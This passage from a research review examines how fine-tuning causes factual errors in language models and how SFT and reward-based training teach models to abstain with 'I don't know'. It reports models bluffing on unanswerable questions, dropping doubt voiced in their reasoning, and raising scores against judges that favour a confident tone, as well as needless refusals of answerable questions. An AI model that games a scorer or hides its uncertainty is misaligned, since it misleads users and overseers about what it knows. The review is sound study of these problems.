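The overlap measures how closely the keys of Bergadena and Milan align. Because the keys are similar, some of the push towards Greece for Bergadena leaks into the answer for Milan. One leak rarely changes the answer, but many can add up until another country overtakes Italy. The push towards Greece is just as strong for Loc_fcfb46ee, but its key overlaps less with Milan's, so less of the push leaks.

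For *M* new facts, the total disturbance to a stored fact depends on

S = M × average squared overlap

The model is more likely to get the stored fact wrong when S or the learning rate is high. It is less likely to do so when the right answer had a large lead before fine-tuning, or when the keys have more dimensions and so more room to differ.

The theory puts the four kinds of name in the right order, but its predictions are less accurate when both the number and the kind of facts change. If we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000, because a squared overlap is at most 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes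 from a component that all the keys share, and pushes towards many different countries would largely cancel along that component. Kaplan and colleagues do not make this comparison. They present the theory as qualitative and acknowledge that some of its simplifying assumptions do not hold in their experiments.

In this model, fine-tuning leaves the term that links Milan to Italy in place and only adds others that can outweigh it, so a "forgotten" answer may still be in the network. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors may be failures of recall. Similarly, *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of capability. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, a few worked examples in the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, which also suggests that the model kept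 much of its capability.

### Attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to how the model processes the question. In their experiments with invented biographies, the model's attention to people's names fell along with its accuracy, so it relied more on the rest of the question, such as "What major did … study?"

Dang and colleagues tested whether the change in attention caused the errors by penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs during fine-tuning. The penalty greatly reduced errors on the type of fact that had been unknown in training and on a separate set of real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell even further than it had without the penalty, so weaker attention to the name cannot be the whole cause. They observe that the penalty also blocks the increase in attention that normally comes from training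 on known facts. The penalty may also work much as self-distillation does, by limiting changes to the network in general.

Their repair, ending the training with known facts, gives stronger evidence that the stored facts survive. It helped even when these final examples made up only 5 per cent of the data, and it also reduced errors on a type of fact they left out. The examples never mentioned the people in the test, so they could not have retaught the missing answers. The model must have kept many of those answers but lost its usual way of reaching them.

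The errors spread to other questions mainly through shared wording. In one experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about people it did not know, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. Accuracy on the same kind of question about people it did know fell by 25.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words.

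This account has something in common with both habit and interference. A model that answers from the wording of the question and neglects the name is guessing instead of recalling a fact it still has. The two papers may also describe the same damage at different points. In Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment, training only the feed-forward layers, with the attention weights fixed, did as much harm as training everything. Attention also depends on the output of the feed-forward layers, so disturbed representations could cause the shift that Dang and colleagues measured. This is an inference from the two papers together, and it would need its own experiment.

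### What the habit explanation can still account for

The random-identifier test rules out a habit of guessing whatever the question looks like, but the model could have learned a narrower habit. All the random identifiers begin with "Loc_", so a model could learn to guess when it sees that prefix and to recall when it sees an ordinary name. Bergadena has no such prefix, and a model that learns to guess about names like it may also guess about Milan. This habit would produce the graded losses too. Kaplan and colleagues do not raise this possibility, but it fits evidence cited by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. The wrong answers about Milan could help decide between the two explanations, because interference should favour the countries assigned to the most similar names, while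 a guessing habit should favour common answers.

Random identifiers are also unlike the new facts in ordinary training data. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts in their own study, partly because most new facts are about subjects already in the model's training data, such as a famous person whose birthplace the model hasn't learned. The near-zero loss with random identifiers helps identify the cause, but it is little reason to expect the same result with real data.

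Interference from new facts cannot explain all the damage either. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on HighlyKnown facts, with no new facts to interfere, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions still fell from about 16 per cent to below 5. They suggest that the training strengthened a way of retrieving answers that works for well-stored facts but fails for weakly stored ones.

Gekhman and colleagues found harm on relations absent from training, and concluded from this that the model had probably learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. The finding looks like a further difficulty for interference. If interference is local, training on where one thing is located should not affect the model's answers about who founded another.

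But two relations can involve the same kinds of subject. The training questions were about where organisations were founded, and the unrelated ones were about who founded them. In the associative-memory account, the overlap depends on the subjects, so learning where one company was founded could disturb the stored founder of another. The questions also share words, and errors spread through shared words in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Interference is therefore compatible with the result, and we would expect it to cause a smaller loss on unrelated relations. We would expect the same from a habit that carries over only partly to new questions. Reconciling interference with the result also relies on inference, since Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting only on the relations used in training.

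The largest gap in the case against the habit explanation is the choice of questions. Like Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, so their measure would not detect a model that kept every fact but learned to guess when it did not know the answer. They do not state this limit, but it follows from how they define the measure. For the same reason, their results cannot show whether fine-tuning makes a model less likely to say when it does not know an answer.

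There is some evidence that the model learned to guess. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, training on answers full of claims the model didn't know almost eliminated its abstentions, although the number of abstention examples stayed the same. Forgetting alone would not obviously have this effect, since a model that knows less has more reason to abstain.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and answers, after which it admitted ignorance much less often. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A probe trained on the model before fine-tuning still worked well on the fine-tuned model. This fits the habit explanation, in which the internal signal remains intact but the model's behaviour no longer follows it.

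Shi and colleagues did not sort the training facts by whether the model knew them, so the study does not show that unknown facts were responsible. A training set that answers every question might discourage "I don't know" even if the model knew all the answers. The probe test also used questions with false premises, and a model might recognise a false premise without checking whether it knows a particular fact.

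Shi and colleagues also report that 60 training steps on data with "I don't know" examples restored much of the model's honesty, which they take as a sign that its awareness of its own ignorance had survived. Their fuller results, which report discrimination under another name, weaken this argument. On the false-premise questions, retraining with these examples raised the F1 score, a common measure of how well a model picks out unanswerable questions, from 57 to 69, but discrimination fell from 23 points to 21. F1 can rise just because a model declines more often, so the retraining may have brought back "I don't know" responses without tying them any more closely to the questions that call for them.

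Combining these designs would better test whether the model learned to guess. Researchers could start with a model that reliably says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, fine-tune it on facts it doesn't know about random identifiers, and then ask it ordinary questions whose answers it never knew. If it began to guess while its accuracy on known facts held steady, it would have learned to guess without forgetting what it knew.

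## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" from examples

A developer can quiz a model before fine-tuning it and attach "I don't know" only to the questions it fails. This addresses Goldberg's objection that "I don't know" examples are unlikely to help because a developer cannot see what a model knows. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters which questions get the label.

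They used Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a large set of short trivia questions. For each question, they sampled 12 answers from the pre-trained model and used the number of wrong ones to score how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same task, each with different labels.

| Labels in the training data | Responses as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
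| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstains |

Two of the copies saw the same number of abstentions, but only the one that saw them on unfamiliar questions learned when to abstain. The copy that saw them on random questions learned the phrase but used it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, a discrimination of about zero.

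### The blind guess

When a question is familiar, the pre-trained network already links it to its answer, and fine-tuning can easily make that answer more probable. An unfamiliar question has no such link. The network can still reduce its training error by learning what the responses to unfamiliar questions have in common. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess", because it ignores what the question asks. It is the distribution over responses, P(y), that minimises

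Σᵢ loss(P(y), label of example i)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. In SFT, the best P(y) is simply the frequency of each response among those examples. If they all carry the label "I don't know", the blind guess is to abstain. If they carry true answers, no single answer fits them all, and the blind guess is something that merely looks like an answer, such as a plausible name. Kang and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They found the same pattern when they trained models with rewards.

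A multiple-choice experiment with MMLU shows the effect most clearly. Two models were trained on different sets of questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, while the second shifted towards B and C.

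This result is evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. Forgetting would not make a model prefer B and C, so the model must have learned that preference from the unfamiliar examples, and it applied it mainly to questions beyond its knowledge. The experiment does not show that such guessing causes the errors on previously known facts, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to interference. It fits the results of Becker and colleagues, whose models abstained far less when the other training answers also contained many claims the models did not know.

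### Errors avoided and right answers lost

Even well-placed labels reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly, as Gekhman and colleagues found with PaLM 2-S. In a training set of half Known and half Unknown facts, they changed every Unknown answer to "I don't know". At early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent for the model that answered everything. The table shows these results per 100 questions, alongside a hypothetical model that abstains equally often but at random.

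| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true answers only | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0% |
| Same model, abstaining at random | 25.2 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 43.0% |
| Trained with "I don't know" on Unknown facts | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 61.8% |

Declining questions at random would leave accuracy at 43 per cent, because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion. The rise to 61.8 per cent must therefore come from better answers or from disproportionately declining questions the model would have got wrong. Better answers probably explain little of it, because deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at early stopping.

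If the relabelled model would otherwise have given the same answers as the ordinary one, it declined about 35 of the 57 questions it would have got wrong and 7 of the 43 it would have got right. It therefore lost one right answer for every five errors it avoided, and its discrimination is about 0.61 − 0.16 = 0.45.

After 50 epochs, the relabelled model was still right on 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered, while the ordinary model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent. But the relabelled model now answered only 55.6 per cent of the questions, so its right answers fell from 36 to 34 per 100 questions. The ordinary model lost about twice as many.

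### R-Tuning and conflicting labels

R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2023) was the early standard method for this kind of training. The model answers each training question once. If the answer is wrong, the developer adds an expression of uncertainty after the true answer in the training data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the whole set. Other versions replace the true answer with "I don't know".

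Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call the version with replaced answers Cor-RAIT, and report that it makes models decline many questions they could have answered. They trace this to two kinds of faulty label. One arises when the network represents two questions almost identically but the questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model is asked for the capitals of two obscure districts, splits its probability about evenly between two candidates for each, and happens to get one right. Its uncertainty is the same for both questions, yet one example trains it to answer and the other to abstain. Zhu and colleagues found that many "I don't know" examples had a close match among the examples that kept their answers. The network cannot easily fit both labels, so it also learns to abstain on questions it can answer.

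The other fault is that labels become outdated. Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so a question it failed beforehand may become answerable while still labelled "I don't know". To test for this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered most reliably. Among the MMLU questions where the model had given the right letter a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69 per cent. This overstates the problem, because even a tiny rise counts, and the model may still not have known the answers to most of these questions. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer rather than choose a letter, the share was only 12 to 23 per cent.

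Their remedy, CRaFT, removes both kinds of example before the main training. It discards failed questions on which the model improved during the trial run. It then keeps only the remaining questions that the model answered correctly with the most certainty or failed with the least. This reduces the conflict between labels, but it tends to leave out questions that the model answers wrongly with confidence, where a user would most need a warning.

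Zhu and colleagues score each model by

right answers − wrong answers × (right answers before training ÷ wrong answers before training)

with all answers given as percentages of the test questions. The score is zero for a model that abstains at random. On MMLU, CRaFT raised Llama 3 8B's score from Cor-RAIT's 20.4 to 34.0. It did so by cutting wrong answers from 21.6 to 9.6 per cent, while right answers also fell, from 63.9 to 53.3. CRaFT therefore made the model better at choosing what to decline, but it did not reduce the number of right answers that the model withheld.

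Conflicting labels may not explain all the needless abstention in these experiments. Four of every five training examples were labelled "I don't know", which would itself push a model towards declining to answer. The way a developer updates the weights also affects abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, describes a study by Brahman and colleagues in which updating all the weights caused both needless abstention and a loss of general ability. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, reduced both problems.

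### From one set of questions to another

A model that has learned to link "I don't know" to its own ignorance should also abstain appropriately on questions unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that R-Tuning teaches this general skill. In their survey, Wen and colleagues contrasted this claim with a negative result from an appendix to *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), in which Feng and colleagues found that training on abstention examples generalised poorly across subject areas and models. The survey gives no figures for either claim.

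Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and also tested it on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. The table shows the model's right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, followed by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Method | TriviaQA: right / wrong | Accuracy when answering | Natural Questions: right / wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
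| No fine-tuning | 66.8 / 33.2 | 66.8% | 40.3 / 59.7 | 40.3% |
| Prompt asking the model to admit ignorance | 53.9 / 20.8 | 72.2% | 31.1 / 38.6 | 44.6% |
| Cor-RAIT | 45.4 / 13.2 | 77.5% | 17.2 / 25.6 | 40.2% |
| CRaFT | 43.5 / 10.9 | 80.0% | 19.0 / 27.5 | 40.9% |

On TriviaQA, both training methods helped the model choose which questions to answer. On Natural Questions, the model trained with Cor-RAIT declined more than half the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than the untuned model was on the full set. Declining questions at random would have given the same result. Adding a sentence to the prompt worked better and required no training.

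Poor transfer of abstention may not be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on trivia answers alone, with no "I don't know" labels, cut accuracy on answered Natural Questions items to about 30 per cent, so the models trained to abstain may still have chosen well which questions to answer, given the facts they could recall. With the older Llama 2 7B, Cor-RAIT raised this accuracy from 29 to 37 per cent, and CRaFT raised it to 41. Transfer seems to depend on the model, as Feng and colleagues reported.

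A broader test needs questions that are unanswerable for reasons other than the model's ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when asking how much medicine to give it. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

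To see what each stage of training contributes, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. SFT improved recall on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. They suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. If so, the model had learned to abstain on the kinds of question it saw in training and to answer the rest.

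Fine-tuning models to reason step by step also made them abstain less. Two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were fine-tuned from. They also abstained less on mathematics and science problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted necessary information, and often invented what was missing. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

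The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but do not abstain. In these cases, the models seem to lack a connection between the signal that they should abstain and the words "I don't know".

Recall alone would reward a model that always abstained, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom abstained when they didn't need to. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later ones have not clearly overcome the problem. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models and found that neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

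Thakur and colleagues asked models unanswerable questions about features of the computer game *Minecraft* that appeared after the models' training. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item does not exist and so gives none. They call this *premise denial*. Pointing out a false premise is another of the markers that Schulman hoped to teach, but here the model did it without any evidence that the premise was false. Turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models when they had no documents to consult, mostly because denials replaced admissions of ignorance. The findings on reasoning and release date, and therefore any conclusions about progress, change if denials count as abstentions.

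Documents made a much larger difference than release date. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 6 per cent of the unanswerable questions when it relied on memory. When it received five passages that lacked the answer, it abstained on 83 per cent, and it still attempted about 96 per cent of the answerable questions. A labeller can see whether a passage contains an answer but not whether a network's weights do. We would expect this contrast if training ties "I don't know" more firmly to the condition that labellers can check, although Thakur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

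### When a model declines almost everything

An abstention rate near 100 per cent on unanswerable questions can look like success. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept images and text, before and after post-training on 10,000 examples, using 900 questions that the accompanying images could not answer. In the table, "mixed" responses combine words of abstention with an attempt to answer, and the figure is the higher of the rates with and without the added instruction.

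| Model | Declined before SFT | Declined after SFT | Declined after SFT, with an instruction to abstain if evidence is lacking | Mixed responses after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 99.7% | up to 30.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 98.3% | up to 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 99.9% | up to 17.7% |

A mixed response contains the marker but may still give the user an unsupported answer. The main effect remained when these responses were excluded, so SFT did greatly increase abstention. But because every question in the main test was unanswerable, the table gives only one of the two rates needed to calculate discrimination.

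To check for needless abstention, Suresh and colleagues asked each model to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and none declined. This rules out a model that declines everything, but a request for a description looks so different from the test questions that a model could pass by describing images and declining specific questions about them. A harder test would be to ask answerable questions of the same form about the same images.

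The untuned models' decisions also depended on more than the image. In 14 to 24 per cent of cases, moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered. The change went in opposite directions for the InternVL and Qwen models.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, included questions that the model could answer, which made up 60 per cent of the test. The images were clear, but the questions required specialised knowledge. With worked examples in the prompt, SFT taught LLaVA-1.5 13B to decline 39.8 out of every 40 questions it could not answer. However, its right answers fell from 49.6 to 27.5 per cent of the whole test. The combined share of right answers and correct abstentions fell slightly, from 69.4 to 67.3 per cent.

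Without worked examples in the prompt, the same training raised the combined share from 54.2 to 73.5 per cent, but right answers again fell, from 49.9 to 34.4 per cent. The untuned model had rarely abstained under this prompt, so the combined share had more room to rise. On a test that used only unknown questions, the tuned model would have scored almost perfectly under both prompts.

### Better labels and finer grades of knowledge

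Several methods from 2026 try to choose the training examples more carefully. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each example in an ordinary SFT set affected abstention, then rewrote the responses to the most influential 2.5 per cent as abstentions. Across four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, this raised recall on unanswerable questions more than rewriting the same number of random examples did. Rewriting the chosen responses as direct answers lowered recall. Deleting the chosen examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Recall would also rise in a model that abstained indiscriminately, but Luo and colleagues report that the changes stayed concentrated on the intended behaviour.

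Other methods replace the single right-or-wrong check with a better measure of knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces, instead samples five answers to each question under different prompts. The share of correct answers becomes the question's knowledge score, and each example then counts in training with the weight

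(5 × knowledge score + 1) ÷ 6

A fact that the model always recalls counts six times as much as one it never recalls, which should limit the harm from training on unknown facts. If the score is zero, the training response is the true answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. The token worked better after the answer than in place of it. In tests, its probability stayed near zero until the model had written most of the response, so whether the model produced the token could depend on the answer itself. The user still sees the doubtful answer, so the token is closer to a hedge than to an abstention.

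The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and compared this method with R-Tuning, which used the same token to express uncertainty. We can use the published accuracy and error figures to calculate how often each model flagged its right answers and how often it flagged its wrong ones. The difference between these rates is the model's discrimination.

| Test set | R-Tuning: right / wrong answers flagged | Discrimination | Knowledge-weighted: right / wrong answers flagged | Discrimination |
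|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% / 90% | 0.39 | 11% / 56% | 0.45 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75% / 90% | 0.14 | 22% / 51% | 0.29 |
| SciQ (science) | 44% / 74% | 0.29 | 4% / 22% | 0.19 |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduced needless flags, partly because it flagged fewer answers overall. It separated right from wrong answers twice as well as R-Tuning on the medical questions and slightly better on the general ones. On the science questions it did less well than R-Tuning, and 78 per cent of its wrong answers carried no warning. The paper's headline score favours knowledge weighting on all three sets because that score heavily rewards right answers without a flag.

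Much of the improvement depends on marking the model's sampled answers correctly before training. By default, the method uses another language model as the judge, and its marks agreed with a human annotator's on 93 per cent of a sample from HaluEval. Exact matching with the reference answer agreed on only 63 per cent, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. With exact matching, the method labelled more known facts as unknown, and the resulting model flagged 25 per cent of its right answers on HaluEval, compared with 11 per cent under the default judge.

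The separation also held on two sets of questions outside the training data, RefuNQ and SelfAware, which both include unanswerable questions. The knowledge-weighted model flagged 20 per cent of its right answers on RefuNQ and 17 per cent on SelfAware, and a little over half of its wrong answers on each, for a discrimination of about 0.35 on both sets. R-Tuning flagged more than 70 per cent of the right answers on both. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier methods produced on Natural Questions, but it comes from one small model and from short factual questions like those it trained on.

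## Teaching abstention and confidence by reward

To write "I don't know" labels, someone must first test which questions the model can answer, and the labels go out of date as the model trains. RL avoids both problems because a scorer checks the model's current attempts at each question against an answer key. Right answers are rewarded and wrong ones penalised, so the average score on a question depends on whether the model knows the answer, and the scorer doesn't have to test for that separately.

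### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns R points, a wrong answer W and an abstention A. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns pR + (1 − p)W on average. That beats abstaining when

p > (A − W) ÷ (R − W)

Kang and colleagues showed that "I don't know" labels work only when attached to unfamiliar questions. They also trained Llama 2 7B by RL on MMLU and TriviaQA, using two reward schemes that differed only in the score for abstaining.

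| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Behaviour as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | p = 0 | More and more random guesses |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | p = 0.6 | More and more abstentions |

When abstaining scores the same as an error, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A blind guess at a four-option MMLU question earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so it beats abstaining when abstaining scores −3 but not when it scores 0. Both models still favoured the right answer on familiar questions, so the abstentions under the second scheme did track the model's ignorance. Kang and colleagues plotted behaviour against unfamiliarity and did not test whether the model switched from abstaining to answering when its probability of being correct was near 0.6, where the two score equally on average.

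### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

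Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which an abstention may score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. A developer who picks training methods by these scores will therefore tend to pick ones that produce models that guess. The proof shows which behaviour maximises the score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive.

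*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This common RL algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If right answers earn +1 and everything else earns −1, all responses in a group of errors and abstentions score the same, so none is reinforced. If the group also contains a right answer, training makes both abstentions and errors less likely.

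Wei and colleagues then raised the score for abstaining. The table shows results on CRAG questions with retrieved documents in the prompt. Every column except the last gives percentages of all questions. R-Tuning is the supervised method that labels questions the model got wrong with "I don't know".

| Training | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
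| None | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 52.9% |
| R-Tuning | – | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 59.4% |
| RL, abstaining earns −1 | p = 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60.4% |
| RL, abstaining earns −0.5 | p = 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 68.2% |
| RL, abstaining earns 0 | p = 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74.5% |
| RL, abstaining earns +0.5 | p = 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 76.2% |

Right-or-wrong scoring produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention. Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut errors by about 20 points and right answers by about 4. Assuming the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, the model with the neutral score declined half the questions it would have got wrong and 6 per cent of those it would have got right, a discrimination of about 0.45. The same calculation for R-Tuning, compared with ordinary SFT, gives 0.28. On a subset of questions that almost no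 method answered correctly, the model with the neutral score abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

Wei and colleagues recommend a score of 0 for abstaining, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, is the same as that reward. A user who finds errors more harmful might well prefer the last row. Wei and colleagues also tried giving extra reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed before training, which made the results slightly worse. They suggest that these fixed labels did not keep up with the model's changing knowledge, the same problem Zhu and colleagues had found in supervised training.

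The behaviour also transferred to other datasets, although the model trained only on CRAG. On Natural Questions without documents, its accuracy when answering was 59 per cent, compared with 47 per cent under right-or-wrong scoring. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the figures were 64 and 40 per cent. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which it could mostly solve, it abstained only 2.7 per cent of the time and got 84.6 per cent right.

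The R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3 per cent of the same mathematics problems, but it may have been unable to solve most of those it declined. Ordinary SFT, with no abstention labels, had cut accuracy on GSM8K from 83 to 16 per cent, probably because it taught the model to give answers without working them out. The high abstention rate therefore may not mean that R-Tuning taught the model to abstain regardless of whether it could solve a problem.

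### Problems that have no answer

"I don't know" can also be the right response because a question has no answer, which the question's writer can recognise. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. All four then declined unanswerable problems less often. On UMWP, a human-labelled set, the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined such problems fell from 30 to 8 per cent.

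They then had OpenAI's o3-mini make ordinary problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and made these a tenth of the training data. In a manual check, 87 per cent of the rewritten problems were sound. The model earned a point for answering "I don't know" to the unanswerable problems and for answering the rest correctly. The table shows how often three of the models declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training. SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

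| Model | UMWP: answers only → mixed | SelfAware: answers only → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model barely learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training data.

Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Their results for mathematics do show better discrimination. After mixed training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct still got 85 per cent of GSM8K right, so it declined at most 15 per cent of those problems. Taking GSM8K as the answerable comparison for UMWP, its discrimination was at least 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, whereas after answer-only training it was at most 0.08. They report no results on answerable factual questions, so we can't tell how many of those the model would decline,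 and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100 per cent on SelfAware.

The reward also did not teach the model to say "I don't know" when it did not know the answer to an answerable problem. On answerable problems, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both received zero reward, so the model still had an incentive to guess.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report both rates needed for discrimination in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct by SFT on 4,600 worked examples and then by RL on the same kind of altered mathematics problems. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the response correctly identified what was missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. This reward encourages guessing even more strongly when an answer exists, because an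 honest abstention scores lower than an error.

Their main test, Abstain-Test, draws mostly on the same sources as the SFT examples.

| Version | "I don't know": unanswerable / answerable | Discrimination | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.4% / 18.8% | −0.09 | 48.8% |
| Untuned, examples in the prompt | 59.2% / 23.2% | 0.36 | 50.4% |
| SFT only | 51.9% / 17.3% | 0.35 | 55.4% |
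| SFT, also on the RL questions | 78.4% / 24.1% | 0.54 | 47.1% |
| RL only | 65.1% / 12.5% | 0.53 | 53.3% |
| SFT, then RL (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% / 20.4% | 0.48 | 57.2% |

The untuned model answered "I don't know" more often when a question had an answer than when it didn't. Abstain-R1 reversed this, and almost all of the added abstention was on unanswerable questions. Supervised training on the RL questions, with reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, made the model slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, but RL preserved more of its correct answers. We expect supervised examples to work well on this task because the labeller can see whether a question is answerable, which leaves less missing information for the reward to supply.

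Removing the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions raised the two abstention rates to 82.4 and 36.2 per cent. Discrimination barely changed, at 0.46, so the penalty mainly controlled how often the model abstained. The SFT stage improved the explanations. With RL alone, the model correctly identified the missing information on 8.5 per cent of unanswerable questions, against 55.1 per cent with the full method.

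The training transferred modestly to other benchmarks. On Abstain-QA, which Liang and colleagues kept out of training, discrimination rose from 0.15 to 0.23. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent, but there is again no figure for answerable questions.

### Scorers that reward a confident tone

All these rewards depend on a scorer that can recognise a right answer. A biography or a piece of advice usually has no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge it. Schulman had acknowledged that human labellers sometimes approved what sounded right. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar weakness in language-model judges, which favour longer responses even when these contain errors and often mark fluent fabrications as correct. A model trained against such a judge can raise its score by sounding confident. Four of the ten benchmarks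 that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models for grading.

Kang and colleagues found one way this goes wrong. They trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, and varied only the unfamiliar training examples. When all of those examples were correct answers, the reward model came to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including wrong ones. When all were incorrect, it rated unfamiliar answers as incorrect. When a reward model lacks the relevant fact, its score is therefore a guess, and if that guess is too high, RL will reinforce made-up answers. Kang and colleagues therefore built reward models that avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Language models trained with these wrote more factually accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

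### Paying for honest confidence

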